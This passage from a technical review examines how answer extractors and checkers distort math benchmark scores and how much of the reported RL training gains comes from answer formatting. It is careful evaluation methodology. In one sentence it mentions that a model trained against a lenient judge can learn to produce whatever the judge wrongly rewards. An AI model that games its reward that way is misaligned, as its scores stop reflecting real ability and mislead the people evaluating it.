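| With format instruction | Tolerant | 100% | 76.6% | 100% | 85.0% |

The first two rows are scores for the same responses. The tolerant parser marked 43 more of the 512 answers correct and rejected none that the original parser had accepted, a gain of 8.4 points (95% confidence interval 6.05 to 10.94). The original parser had failed to read 59 responses, and nearly three quarters of those contained the right answer.

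Almost all of the format instruction's apparent benefit came from making answers readable by the original parser. With that parser, the instruction appears to raise accuracy by about seven points, and a researcher who had only those results might conclude that it helps the model reason. With the tolerant parser, it lowers accuracy by 0.8 points.

The instruction did change the model's final answer on 80 of the 512 problems. Of these answers, 27 went from wrong to right, 31 from right to wrong, and 22 from one wrong answer to another, so average accuracy barely changed. In the 64-problem test, the instruction seemed to lower accuracy by 6.25 points, but with so few problems the confidence interval ran from a loss of 15.6 points to a gain of 3.1. The instruction also shortened the average response in that test from 269 tokens to 207, so it affected how the model worked as well as how it presented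 the result.

Hu and colleagues recommend testing a new parser on stored responses before editing the prompt. Their figures come from one small model and GSM8K's training problems, so the 8.4 points won't apply to other models. The recommendation should still apply to them, because rescoring stored text can't change the mathematics in it.

### The language gap in MGSM

MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) consists of 250 GSM8K problems and their translations into ten other languages. Researchers use it to test whether a model that can do arithmetic in English can also do it in Swahili or Bengali. In the Google study *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models on MGSM and at first found large gaps even in widely used languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French.

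Differences in how numbers are written caused part of the problem. The team had used an extractor from the data science site Kaggle. It finds the word for "Answer" in the language being tested, deletes commas, takes the last number after that word, and removes zeros at the end of a decimal. French speakers may write two thousand as 2.000 or 2 000. The extractor treats 2.000 as a decimal and returns 2. From 2 000 it returns 000, because it treats the space as a break between two numbers. Some models also answered in Bengali digits, which didn't match reference answers in Western digits.

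The translations also contained mistakes. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. In another, an orange that costs "5 less" than a watermelon in English costs five times less in German. The team corrected the translations, along with ambiguous wording and one faulty problem in the English original, and wrote a new extractor that takes the last number in the response and handles the different separators. They scored the models with each combination, which for GPT-5 in French gave:

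| Extractor | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle's | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| New | 90.0% | 98.4% |

In French, the new extractor adds 10.0 or 10.4 points, depending on which change is applied first, and the corrected questions add 8.4 or 8.0. Extraction therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement. English accuracy rose to 99.6% with the corrected questions, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three problems, between the two languages.

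French is unusual, however. In German, Japanese, Russian, Swahili and Thai, GPT-5's improvement came entirely from the corrected questions, and the new extractor made no difference. Averaged over the ten languages, GPT-5's gap to English was 5.4 points. The new extractor alone reduced it to about 3.9, the corrected questions alone to 1.8, and both together to 0.4. In Bengali, by contrast, Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 86.4% with the new extractor, while with only the corrected questions it scored 44.0%.

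The evidence on extraction is cleaner than the evidence on translation. When most strong models failed a translated question, the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, checked whether models could now solve it, and repeated the process or reworded the question if they couldn't. This finds real errors, but it also tends to replace correct questions that were just hard for models in that language, which would make a true gap between languages look smaller. Some gaps remained after all the corrections. OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English.

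Peter and colleagues also warn against using their extractor on other tasks without revising it. It removes a final ".00" or ",00" and then deletes every remaining dot and comma. This works for prices and for thousands separators in French, but it would turn an answer of 24.0 into 240.

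## Audits of answer checkers: correct answers refused and wrong answers accepted

Whole-number answers are easy to check once the extractor has found them, but most other answers have several correct forms. A model can write one half as 1/2, 0.5, `\frac{1}{2}` or `\dfrac{1}{2}`, and it can write √8 as 2√2. A checker should accept every correct form and reject every answer with a different value, but no method in use does both perfectly.

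### Ways to decide whether two answers are equal

The oldest method cleans up the two answers and compares them as strings. One rule can replace `\dfrac` with `\frac`, and another can treat 0.5 as 1/2, but a programmer has to think of each rule in advance. No short list of rules will match every root with its simplified form.

A numerical checker converts both answers to decimals and accepts them if they are close enough. It matches 2√2 with √8 without a special rule, and it accepts a rounded value such as 2.8284. If the answers contain variables, the checker can substitute numbers for them. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that recover formulas from data, compares formulas at 1,000 random points. Poorly chosen points can hide a difference. For example, a checker that tests only positive numbers would accept x and |x| as equal.

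A symbolic checker like Minerva's in principle never accepts unequal answers, but it may reject equal ones because it fails to simplify their difference to zero. Better software can't remove this problem completely, because no general procedure can decide whether two formulas are equal, a result that *ERBench* credits to Richardson (1968). This limit rarely matters for short answers. *ERBench* tested a symbolic check and a numerical check on pairs of physics formulas whose relation was known, and neither made a mistake. The symbolic check took 2.55 seconds on average and the numerical check took 0.03.

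Basic versions of the three methods would treat these pairs as follows:

| Answer | Reference | Cleaned strings | Decimals within 1 part in 10,000 | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\dfrac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | equal, given a rule for `\dfrac` | equal | equal |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | equal only with a special rule | equal | equal |
| 2√2 | √8 | different | equal | equal |
| 2.8284 | √8 | different | equal | different |
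| 12,345 | 12,346 | different | equal | different |

An answer can equal the reference answer and still be wrong. If a problem asks for the factors of x² − 2x + 1, a symbolic checker will accept the same expression copied from the question, because it equals (x − 1)². A cruder string comparison would correctly reject it.

Some answers are equal only in context. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a rule-based checker that refused 45° for a trigonometry problem whose reference answer was π/4, although the problem asked for an angle. Such cases are the main argument for using a language model as the checker, either a general-purpose model with suitable instructions or a smaller one trained for the job. It can take the question into account, and it can also match two infinite products that differ only in whether the index is called n or m, which SymPy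 failed to do in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*.

### An audit without any models

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers without using any model's output. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their value, then ran each checker on the original and rewritten versions. Every rejection is an error, so nobody has to read the answers to identify mistakes. To look for false acceptances, Xin changed the value instead, for example by adding one.

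The audit used 4,990 reference answers. Xin generated 2,000 of them because sets and intervals are rare in the real datasets, and the rest came from GSM8K, MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math. Four checkers judged these answers under 43 kinds of rewriting, giving 307,420 verdicts. Two of the checkers were Math-Verify with different settings, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions. The third compared cleaned strings, using rules from DeepSeek's mathematics models. The fourth tried exact string matching first, then decimal comparison with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, then SymPy.

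Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the checker claimed to handle that form of answer. This is fair to the programmers, but it makes the percentages hard to compare. The string checker rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3, and none of these rejections counted against it. The last column below puts the excluded forms back, using the rejection rates that Xin reports for them separately:

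| Checker | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all 31,266 equivalent variants |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned strings | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

On the same variants, the string checker's lead disappears, and it fails on nearly the same ones as the cascade. The cascade never rejected an equal answer that it could parse, but it crashed on 12.7% of the equal answers, and the string checker rejected almost all of those. Xin records crashes separately from rejections because a program that crashed on everything would otherwise seem very good at refusing wrong answers. Benchmarks usually score crashes and rejections alike as zero.

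In Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answers that it should accept. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. It rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation variants, compared with about 3% of all the others. A rule that strips trailing punctuation is much easier to write than a better grammar, although earlier work had blamed such losses on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

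The 93.0% depends partly on the mix of variants, because whitespace and punctuation made up half the test. Models also don't produce these variants equally often. A full stop normally comes after the closing brace of the box, so a good extractor doesn't pass it to the checker. Xin doesn't estimate how much any model's score would change, and the effect could be small for models that box their answers neatly.

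The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the variants, so readers of a paper that names only the library can't be sure how the answers were scored.

### When 12,345 passes for 12,346

The cascade was the only one of the four checkers that accepted numbers off by one. Xin tested this on 1,287 numbers. The cascade rejected every wrong answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The overall false acceptance rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold.

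The cause is the relative tolerance. For an answer a and a reference r, the cascade accepts a if, approximately,

$$|a - r| \le 0.0001 \times |r|.$$

When the reference is 346, the allowed error is 0.0346, so 345 fails. When the reference is 12,346, the allowed error is 1.2346, so 12,345 passes but 12,344 fails. For a reference of one million, the checker would accept any whole number within 100 of it.

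A relative tolerance makes sense for measurements and rounded decimals, but counting problems have exact whole-number answers, and being off by one is a common mistake. The tolerance is too small to accept such a mistake on AIME, where answers never exceed 999, but it can accept one in problems about populations, large sums of money or numbers of arrangements. The checker could avoid this error by requiring exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number. Some checkers also try the reference multiplied and divided by 100, to allow for percentages, and so accept 50 for 0.5.

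### How much comparison costs real models

Audits like Xin's can find faults, but only real responses show how often they matter. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, the rescoring of Qwen3 responses to MATH-500, also covers a larger model, and the scorers disagree about which of the two is better:

| Scorer | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only, cleaned strings | 18.55% | 35.05% |
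| Boxed answers too, cleaned strings | 78.15% | 71.73% |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 94.53% |

The larger model scores 16.5 points higher than the smaller one under the first scorer, but lower under the other two. Reading the boxed answer raises the larger model's score by 36.7 points, and switching to Math-Verify raises it by another 22.8.

Besides decimals and roots, string comparison rejected x² − 2x + 1 as a match for (x − 1)², and `\left(\dfrac{1}{2}\right)` as a match for `\frac{1}{2}`. Its cleaning rules do convert `\dfrac`, so the extra brackets must have caused the second failure. Math-Verify accepted both answers, but it has trouble with answers in words. When a further-trained version of the smaller model ended some responses with lines such as "Answer: Evelyn" and no box, Math-Verify found no answer. Putting the text in a box and checking again recovered 129 of 4,000 responses.

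A wider comparison in *BERT-as-a-Judge* separates losses in finding the answer from losses in comparing it. The prompt asked 36 models to end with "Final answer:", a pattern-matching extractor looked for that phrase, and Math-Verify compared the result with the reference. The study measured the losses against verdicts from Nvidia's Nemotron, a large language model that agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time. On mathematics, over 60% of responses from Llama-3 70B and around 20% of those from Qwen-3 32B were unparseable in this setup. The effect on measured accuracy was quite different for the two:

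| Model | Points lost in parsing | Points lost in comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 29.0 | 1.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 9.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 2.6 | 7.7 | 10.3 |

The largest Llama model fell about 13 places in the mathematics ranking because of its format. Qwen lost only 2.6 points from its unparseable responses, so most of them were probably wrong anyway. Some may have reached the limit of 2,048 tokens before giving an answer. Gemma and Qwen still lost 8 to 10 points each at the comparison step, even though Math-Verify compared the answers. Math-Verify's figure of 96.35% for Qwen3-8B may therefore leave out some correct answers.

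### Recovering refused answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. Human readers checked 200 of these and found one mistake. Answers were wrongly rejected most often because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language, followed by differences in formatting, then in notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality.

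The 38.5% is a share of the checker's rejections, not the share of correct answers it missed. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of about 250,000 problems. If the checker accepted nearly all the rest, it missed roughly one correct answer in ten.

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These rejected 5% to 8% of the correct answers on MATH and 12% to 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of problems. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, probably because strong models solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write.

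A common remedy is to send only the rejected answers to a language model for a second opinion. Huang and colleagues tried this with several models, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard after checking them against human judgments. Their precision and recall figures for Skywork-OR1 imply the following errors for every 1,000 correct answers in the test:

| Checker | Correct answers missed | Wrong answers accepted |
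|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 123 | 11 |
| With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 97 | 44 |
| With general-verifier, a small trained checker | 24 | 20 |
| With xVerify-3B, another trained checker | 42 | 11 |

The second opinion reduced the number of correct answers refused in every case, because it could only add acceptances. The untrained model recovered 26 correct answers but accepted 33 more wrong ones, so it added more errors than it fixed. The first trained checker recovered 99 and accepted about 9 more wrong ones. xVerify accepted hardly any new wrong answers. Whether leniency lets wrong answers through therefore depends on how well the second checker distinguishes unusual correct answers from wrong ones.

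The arrangement can't catch a wrong answer that the first checker has accepted. Rule-based checkers seldom make this mistake when answers are short, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports many such cases for matrices, piecewise functions and similar answers. The paper examines 100 answers that Math-Verify accepted and OpenAI's o3 rejected, and 100 that Math-Verify rejected and o3 accepted. Two people judged each answer and agreed on 168 of the 200. O3 was right on 158 of those, and at least 83 of Math-Verify's errors were false acceptances. Because the sample included equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, these counts don't show how common each error is.

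*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) has the same weakness. It accepts every answer that passes a symbolic check and sends only the rest to a majority vote of three leading language models, so the vote can't catch wrong answers that the check accepted. The vote also gives less protection than three independent opinions would, because language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading judges together provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

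### When the judge is too generous

The same review reports the error rates of two checkers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker missed 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model missed 16.2% and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. The formula for measured accuracy A, with true accuracy c, miss rate m and false acceptance rate f, shows what this does to a comparison. It can be rearranged as

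$$A = f + (1 - m - f)c.$$

The factor in brackets is the share of any real difference between two models that remains in their measured scores, if the checker has the same error rates on both. It is 0.896 for the rule-based checker and 0.502 for the language-model checker. Suppose one model solves 90% of the problems and another 30%. The rule-based checker would score them at 80.6% and 26.9%, and the language-model checker at 78.8% and 48.7%. Because the language-model checker accepts many wrong answers, it would raise the weaker model's score well above 30% and cut the gap between the two from 60 points to about 30.

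Gupta and Joshi also cite a language model trained for scoring that errs in the opposite direction, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of the errors depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a language model.

Language models also sometimes approve responses that contain no answer, an error a simple program would avoid. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3-70B approved single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests a grader based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that was instructed to reject placeholders and incomplete answers. Its only errors on the constructed test cases were accepting three of the 60 empty answers in the AIME and MATH cases.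 An evaluator can prevent this error by scoring empty answers as zero before they reach the judge. The error matters more in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

Instructions can narrow a judge's task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) prints a prompt in which the evaluation platform MathArena tells its judge to treat the reference answer as authoritative and not to solve the problem itself.

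### What the judge gets to read

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on its input and on the length allowed for its reply. They collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a response from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and experts labelled the responses. Each judge saw either only the boxed answer or the full response, which averaged 4,553 tokens. Its reply was limited to either 8 tokens or about 4,000.

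The trained checkers were fairly steady across setups. With short replies, xVerify-9B was right in 89.1% of cases when it saw only the boxed answer and 91.0% when it saw the full response. General-purpose models varied much more. They did poorly with only the boxed answer and a short reply, and improved substantially with more context and room for a longer reply. Several reasoning models produced no usable verdict within 8 tokens.

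Overall accuracy can hide a large change in the type of error an answer checker makes. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct checked full mathematics responses, it accepted 92% of the correct answers with a reply limit of 8 tokens, but only 48% with a limit of 4,000. Its accuracy was 78% in both cases, so it must have accepted far fewer wrong answers with the higher limit. The two setups would give a model being tested very different benchmark scores despite their equal accuracy.

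The trained checkers were stricter than the 8-token Qwen judge. On mathematics, xVerify-9B missed between 35% and 46% of the correct answers, depending on reply length. The exact figures are doubtful because the smallest and largest xVerify models have the same two recall rates, but swapped between the two reply lengths, so one set is probably mislabeled.

A trained checker can be small. *BERT-as-a-Judge* trains a 210-million-parameter model to read the question, the response and the reference, and to output only a verdict. On MATH, the model agreed with the study's labels 93.7% of the time, about the same as a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Pattern matching combined with Math-Verify agreed 73.3% of the time. However, Nemotron labelled both the training data and the test data, so the small checker may partly have learned to repeat Nemotron's mistakes.

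## Reinforcement learning: how much of a reported gain is answer format

Developers also use extractors and checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program scores each one much as a benchmark would, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring solutions more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a typical setup, where the prompt asks for a boxed answer and the program computes the reward from the contents of the box. The model can get more reward by solving more problems or by putting more of its answers in the box. If a benchmark's extractor also reads the box, both changes will raise the measured accuracy.

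A small example shows how training favours the box. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, turns the reward r of each solution into a weight A by comparing it with the other solutions to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a model writes eight solutions, four of them reach the correct answer, and only two of those four put it in a box. The program gives two rewards of 1 and six of 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training makes the two boxed correct solutions more likely, with a weight of 1.73 each, and the other six less likely, with a weight of −0.58 each, including the two that were correct but had no box.

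### Rewarding only the format

Researchers can separate the two effects by rewarding presentation alone. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions), by rewarding every response that contained a box, whatever was in it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, about half the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

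These results don't show that half of the usual gain is formatting, because random rewards, which favour neither boxes nor correct answers, raised accuracy by 21.4 points in the same experiments. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations for that gain. The first is a bias in clipping, a part of the training algorithm, which can strengthen whatever habits a model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that the model has already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that uninformative rewards, including format rewards, make Qwen models retrieve memorised answers. The third explanation is that strong models gain from almost any reward. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little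 from random rewards or got worse, so results from Qwen alone are a poor guide to other families.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, compared format and correctness rewards on several families. Their format reward was more demanding than a check for a box, because SymPy also had to recognise the answer as valid mathematics. For about the first 15 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast with this reward as with one for correct answers, and those steps brought about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the model with the format reward barely improved, even after 100 steps. The final MATH-500 scores were:

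| Starting model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 76.2% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained on mathematics | 31.0% | 59.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.0% | 27.4% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral-7B, from Mistral | 51.4% | 52.0% | 61.8% |

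For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the format reward produced a gain 92% as large as the gain from correctness rewards, compared with 47% in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. The stricter definition of format may explain some of this difference, since a model can't earn the reward with an empty box or an unfinished expression. For Mathstral, the format reward brought only 0.6 points, compared with 10.4 from correctness rewards, so most of that model's gain came from learning which answers were correct.

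Xin and colleagues also tested the clipping explanation. They added a second reward for responses of moderate length, which raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH-500 score to 76.8%, above its score with correctness rewards. When they turned clipping off, this score did not change.

### What a format reward changes

A format reward might raise measured accuracy without producing more correct answers, by helping the extractor find ones it had missed. It might also increase the number of correct answers by getting the model to finish solutions it would otherwise have abandoned.

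*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of the second. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail, which comes down to finding the cube root of 2,048. The reference answer was 12.8, although the root is closer to 12.7, the untrained model's usual answer. Training on this problem still raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%, almost as high as the 73.6% from training on 1,209 problems.

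When the model was trained on the same problem but rewarded for any answer the program could parse, it scored 65.4%. Rewarding format therefore accounted for 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained, and rewarding correct answers added the other 7.4. Those 7.4 points depended on the problem. When Wang and colleagues shortened the sail problem to "Calculate the cube root of 2,048" and rewarded correct answers, the model again reached only 65.4%.

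To look for answers that the extractor had missed, they had QwQ-32B judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not:

| Training step | Responses with a box | Correct by rule-based scorer | Correct by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

At the start of training, the judge found no more correct answers than the rule-based scorer did, so few of the unboxed responses can have contained a correct answer. About 40% of this model's responses to MATH-500 ended in repetition, roughly the share that had no box. Its early losses came mostly from responses that gave no answer. Rewarding the format most likely taught the model to stop repeating itself and give one. This is more than a change of presentation, though it doesn't require any new mathematics.

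### Strict and lenient accuracy during training

In another experiment, the model already gave many correct answers before training, and training mainly put them in a format the grader could parse. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required a correct answer in a box or between a pair of answer tags. They tracked three figures. Strict accuracy counts only correct answers in a box or tags. Lenient accuracy also counts correct answers without them, taking the last number in the text as the answer. The tag rate is the share of responses with a valid box or pair of tags, whether the answer is right or wrong.

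If correct and incorrect responses use the wrapper equally often, the three are related by

$$\text{strict accuracy} = \text{lenient accuracy} \times \text{tag rate}.$$

In the experiments, this held to within 2.5 percentage points. Strict accuracy can thus increase severalfold while lenient accuracy stays the same. On one GSM8K problem, the untrained model correctly calculated the answer, 7, but left out the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

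| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After a short training run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with formatting features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The short run more than tripled strict accuracy but raised lenient accuracy by only 3.3 points. The improvement that carried over to other problems was also mostly in format. After training on GSM8K, a model gained 13 points of strict accuracy on MATH-500 and 3 points of lenient accuracy.

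The last row comes from an experiment in which Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, to find what training had changed. The features that training strengthened most responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark off LaTeX formulas. Strengthening those features in the untrained model reproduced the effect of the short run on all three figures, while strengthening random features did not. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps, which fits the early burst of format learning that Xin and colleagues saw.

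The short run had levelled off because its learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, was shrinking towards zero. When Du and colleagues restarted from that point and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, the tag rate reached 98.3% and strict accuracy 40.8%. Lenient accuracy also reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the untrained model in this comparison. Putting tags around every correct answer the untrained model already gave would have raised strict accuracy only to 30.0%, so at least 10.8 points of the 35.8-point gain in strict accuracy came from additional correct answers.

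The evidence for this improvement is moderate because the test was small. The reported percentages are all consistent with a set of 120 problems, which would mean the model went from 36 correct answers to 49. If the two results were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time.

Additional correct answers don't necessarily reflect a new ability either. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, and sampled 64 solutions to each from the untrained model. It solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its samples were correct. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. That is still a mathematical improvement on a test that allows one attempt, and changing the answer extractor would not have produced it.

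### Gains beyond a format reward

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, looked for improvement that formatting couldn't explain. They rewarded six models for confidence, measured by how strongly each model favoured some next words over others, and never used the reference answers in training. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a format reward. All six had already been trained to follow instructions, so they had less to gain from formatting than the base models in the earlier experiments.

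| Model | MATH-500 before | Format reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.6% | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.8% | 55.8% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 74.4% | 75.6% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.4% | 87.3% | 88.2% |

On average, the format reward added 1.9 points and the confidence reward 5.0. The largest difference was on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11.0% to 15.6% with the format reward and to 27.0% with the confidence reward.

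Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, except on GSM8K. This doesn't leak the answers, but the improvement might not carry over to new problems. On GSM8K, which has separate training problems, the confidence reward did better than the format reward for three models and slightly worse for the other three. Mistral gained about 10 points more from the confidence reward, and the other differences were at most one point. The results on MATH-500 and AIME are good evidence that training can add more than format, but the evidence that this carries over to new problems is much weaker.

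### Understated baselines

Understating the untrained model's score inflates the reported gain from training. In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, the one-example study and three papers on confidence rewards. Most of the seven reported an accuracy for the untrained model that was well below the figure in Qwen's own releases or in standardised evaluations by other researchers. In several cases, the accuracy reported after training was lower than what others had measured for the untrained model.

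Chandak and colleagues suspect causes such as poor answer formats and parsing, unsuitable sampling temperatures (which control how random a model's word choices are), token limits that were too low, and prompts without worked examples. An evaluator can fix any of these without training the model. Chandak and colleagues therefore don't count a training method as improving a model's reasoning if it only makes up for these problems.

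The first version of *Spurious Rewards* put the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 49% on MATH-500. It reported gains of 16.4 points from the format reward and 28.8 from rewarding correct answers, which put the trained models at about 65% and 78%. The essay cites a standardised result of 64.3% for the untrained model, and measured from that baseline, the gains shrink to about 1 and 13 points. By this comparison, the format reward did little more than make up for a bad test setup, but rewarding correct answers still improved accuracy considerably.

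The calculation assumes that a better test would raise only the untrained model's score. If it also raised the trained models' scores, the reported gains could be about right. Checking this would require running both the untrained and trained models through the same test, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual responses.

Worked examples also indicate how much an untrained model can do. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's prompt, along with a solution the model had written. This raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, while training on the same problem raised it to 79.2%. Qwen's four official examples raised it to only 59.2%, so even a baseline with examples can be much too low. Du and colleagues found that the effect of examples varied by benchmark. On GSM8K, worked examples raised an untrained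 model from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly matching the 76.0% it reached through training. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, far short of the trained model's 61.4%.

### Scoring the same responses twice

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, ran the missing comparison for a group of released models. Lyu generated responses from base models and from the versions that other teams had trained with verifiable rewards, then scored all the responses with two kinds of extractor. The first kind came from public evaluation and training code. The difference that such an extractor finds between the trained model and the base model is the reported gain. The second was a single fixed extractor that Lyu wrote to treat both models alike. It accepts an answer in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or on a line of its own. If it finds none of these, it counts the response as wrong. The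 quantities are

$$\text{format gain} = \text{reported gain} - \text{fixed-extractor gain}, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{\text{format gain}}{\text{reported gain}}.$$

The earlier formula for measured accuracy shows what the format gain consists of. Suppose the public extractor never accepts a wrong answer and the fixed extractor makes no mistakes. With true accuracy c and the public extractor's miss rate m, before and after training, the reported gain is

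$$(c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}) + (c_{\text{before}}\,m_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{after}}\,m_{\text{after}}).$$

The first bracket is the real improvement. The second is the format gain, which is the share of all questions whose correct answers were lost before training minus the share lost afterwards.

In one question from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Anna runs 100 metres in 20 seconds and the model must find her average speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version ends with `\boxed{B}`. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks only the trained model correct. Across 500 questions, this extractor reports a gain of 30.6 points, while the fixed extractor reports 9.8. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, a format share of 68%.

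Other extractors give still different results for the same responses:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simple-evals | a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math's evaluator | the box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | a stated answer, in the box or the text | +9.8 |
| The original MATH evaluator | the last box | +30.6 |

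Even 9.8 points probably overstates the gain. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses but in only 7 of the trained model's. Qwen's extractor found the correct answer in 43 of those 56. Many of them had the chosen option written out on a separate line, and some had "boxed{B}" without the backslash. When language models graded the responses to a sample of 80 questions, both models scored 90.0%, so training may have barely improved the answers on this test.

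### The pooled result and its limits

Lyu repeated the comparison on ARC-Challenge and two broader multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, using four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. All the trained versions were SimpleRL releases from one group, trained on mathematics problems. Across 46 combinations of models, test, prompt and extractor, the average reported gain was 22.5 points and the average fixed-extractor gain was 4.0 points. The pooled format share was 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 87%.

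The cause was a change in where the models wrote their answers. Among responses the fixed extractor could read, 29.5% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 66.9% of those from the trained models. Asking for a box in the prompt helped the base models a little. The format share was 79% with that instruction and 86% without it.

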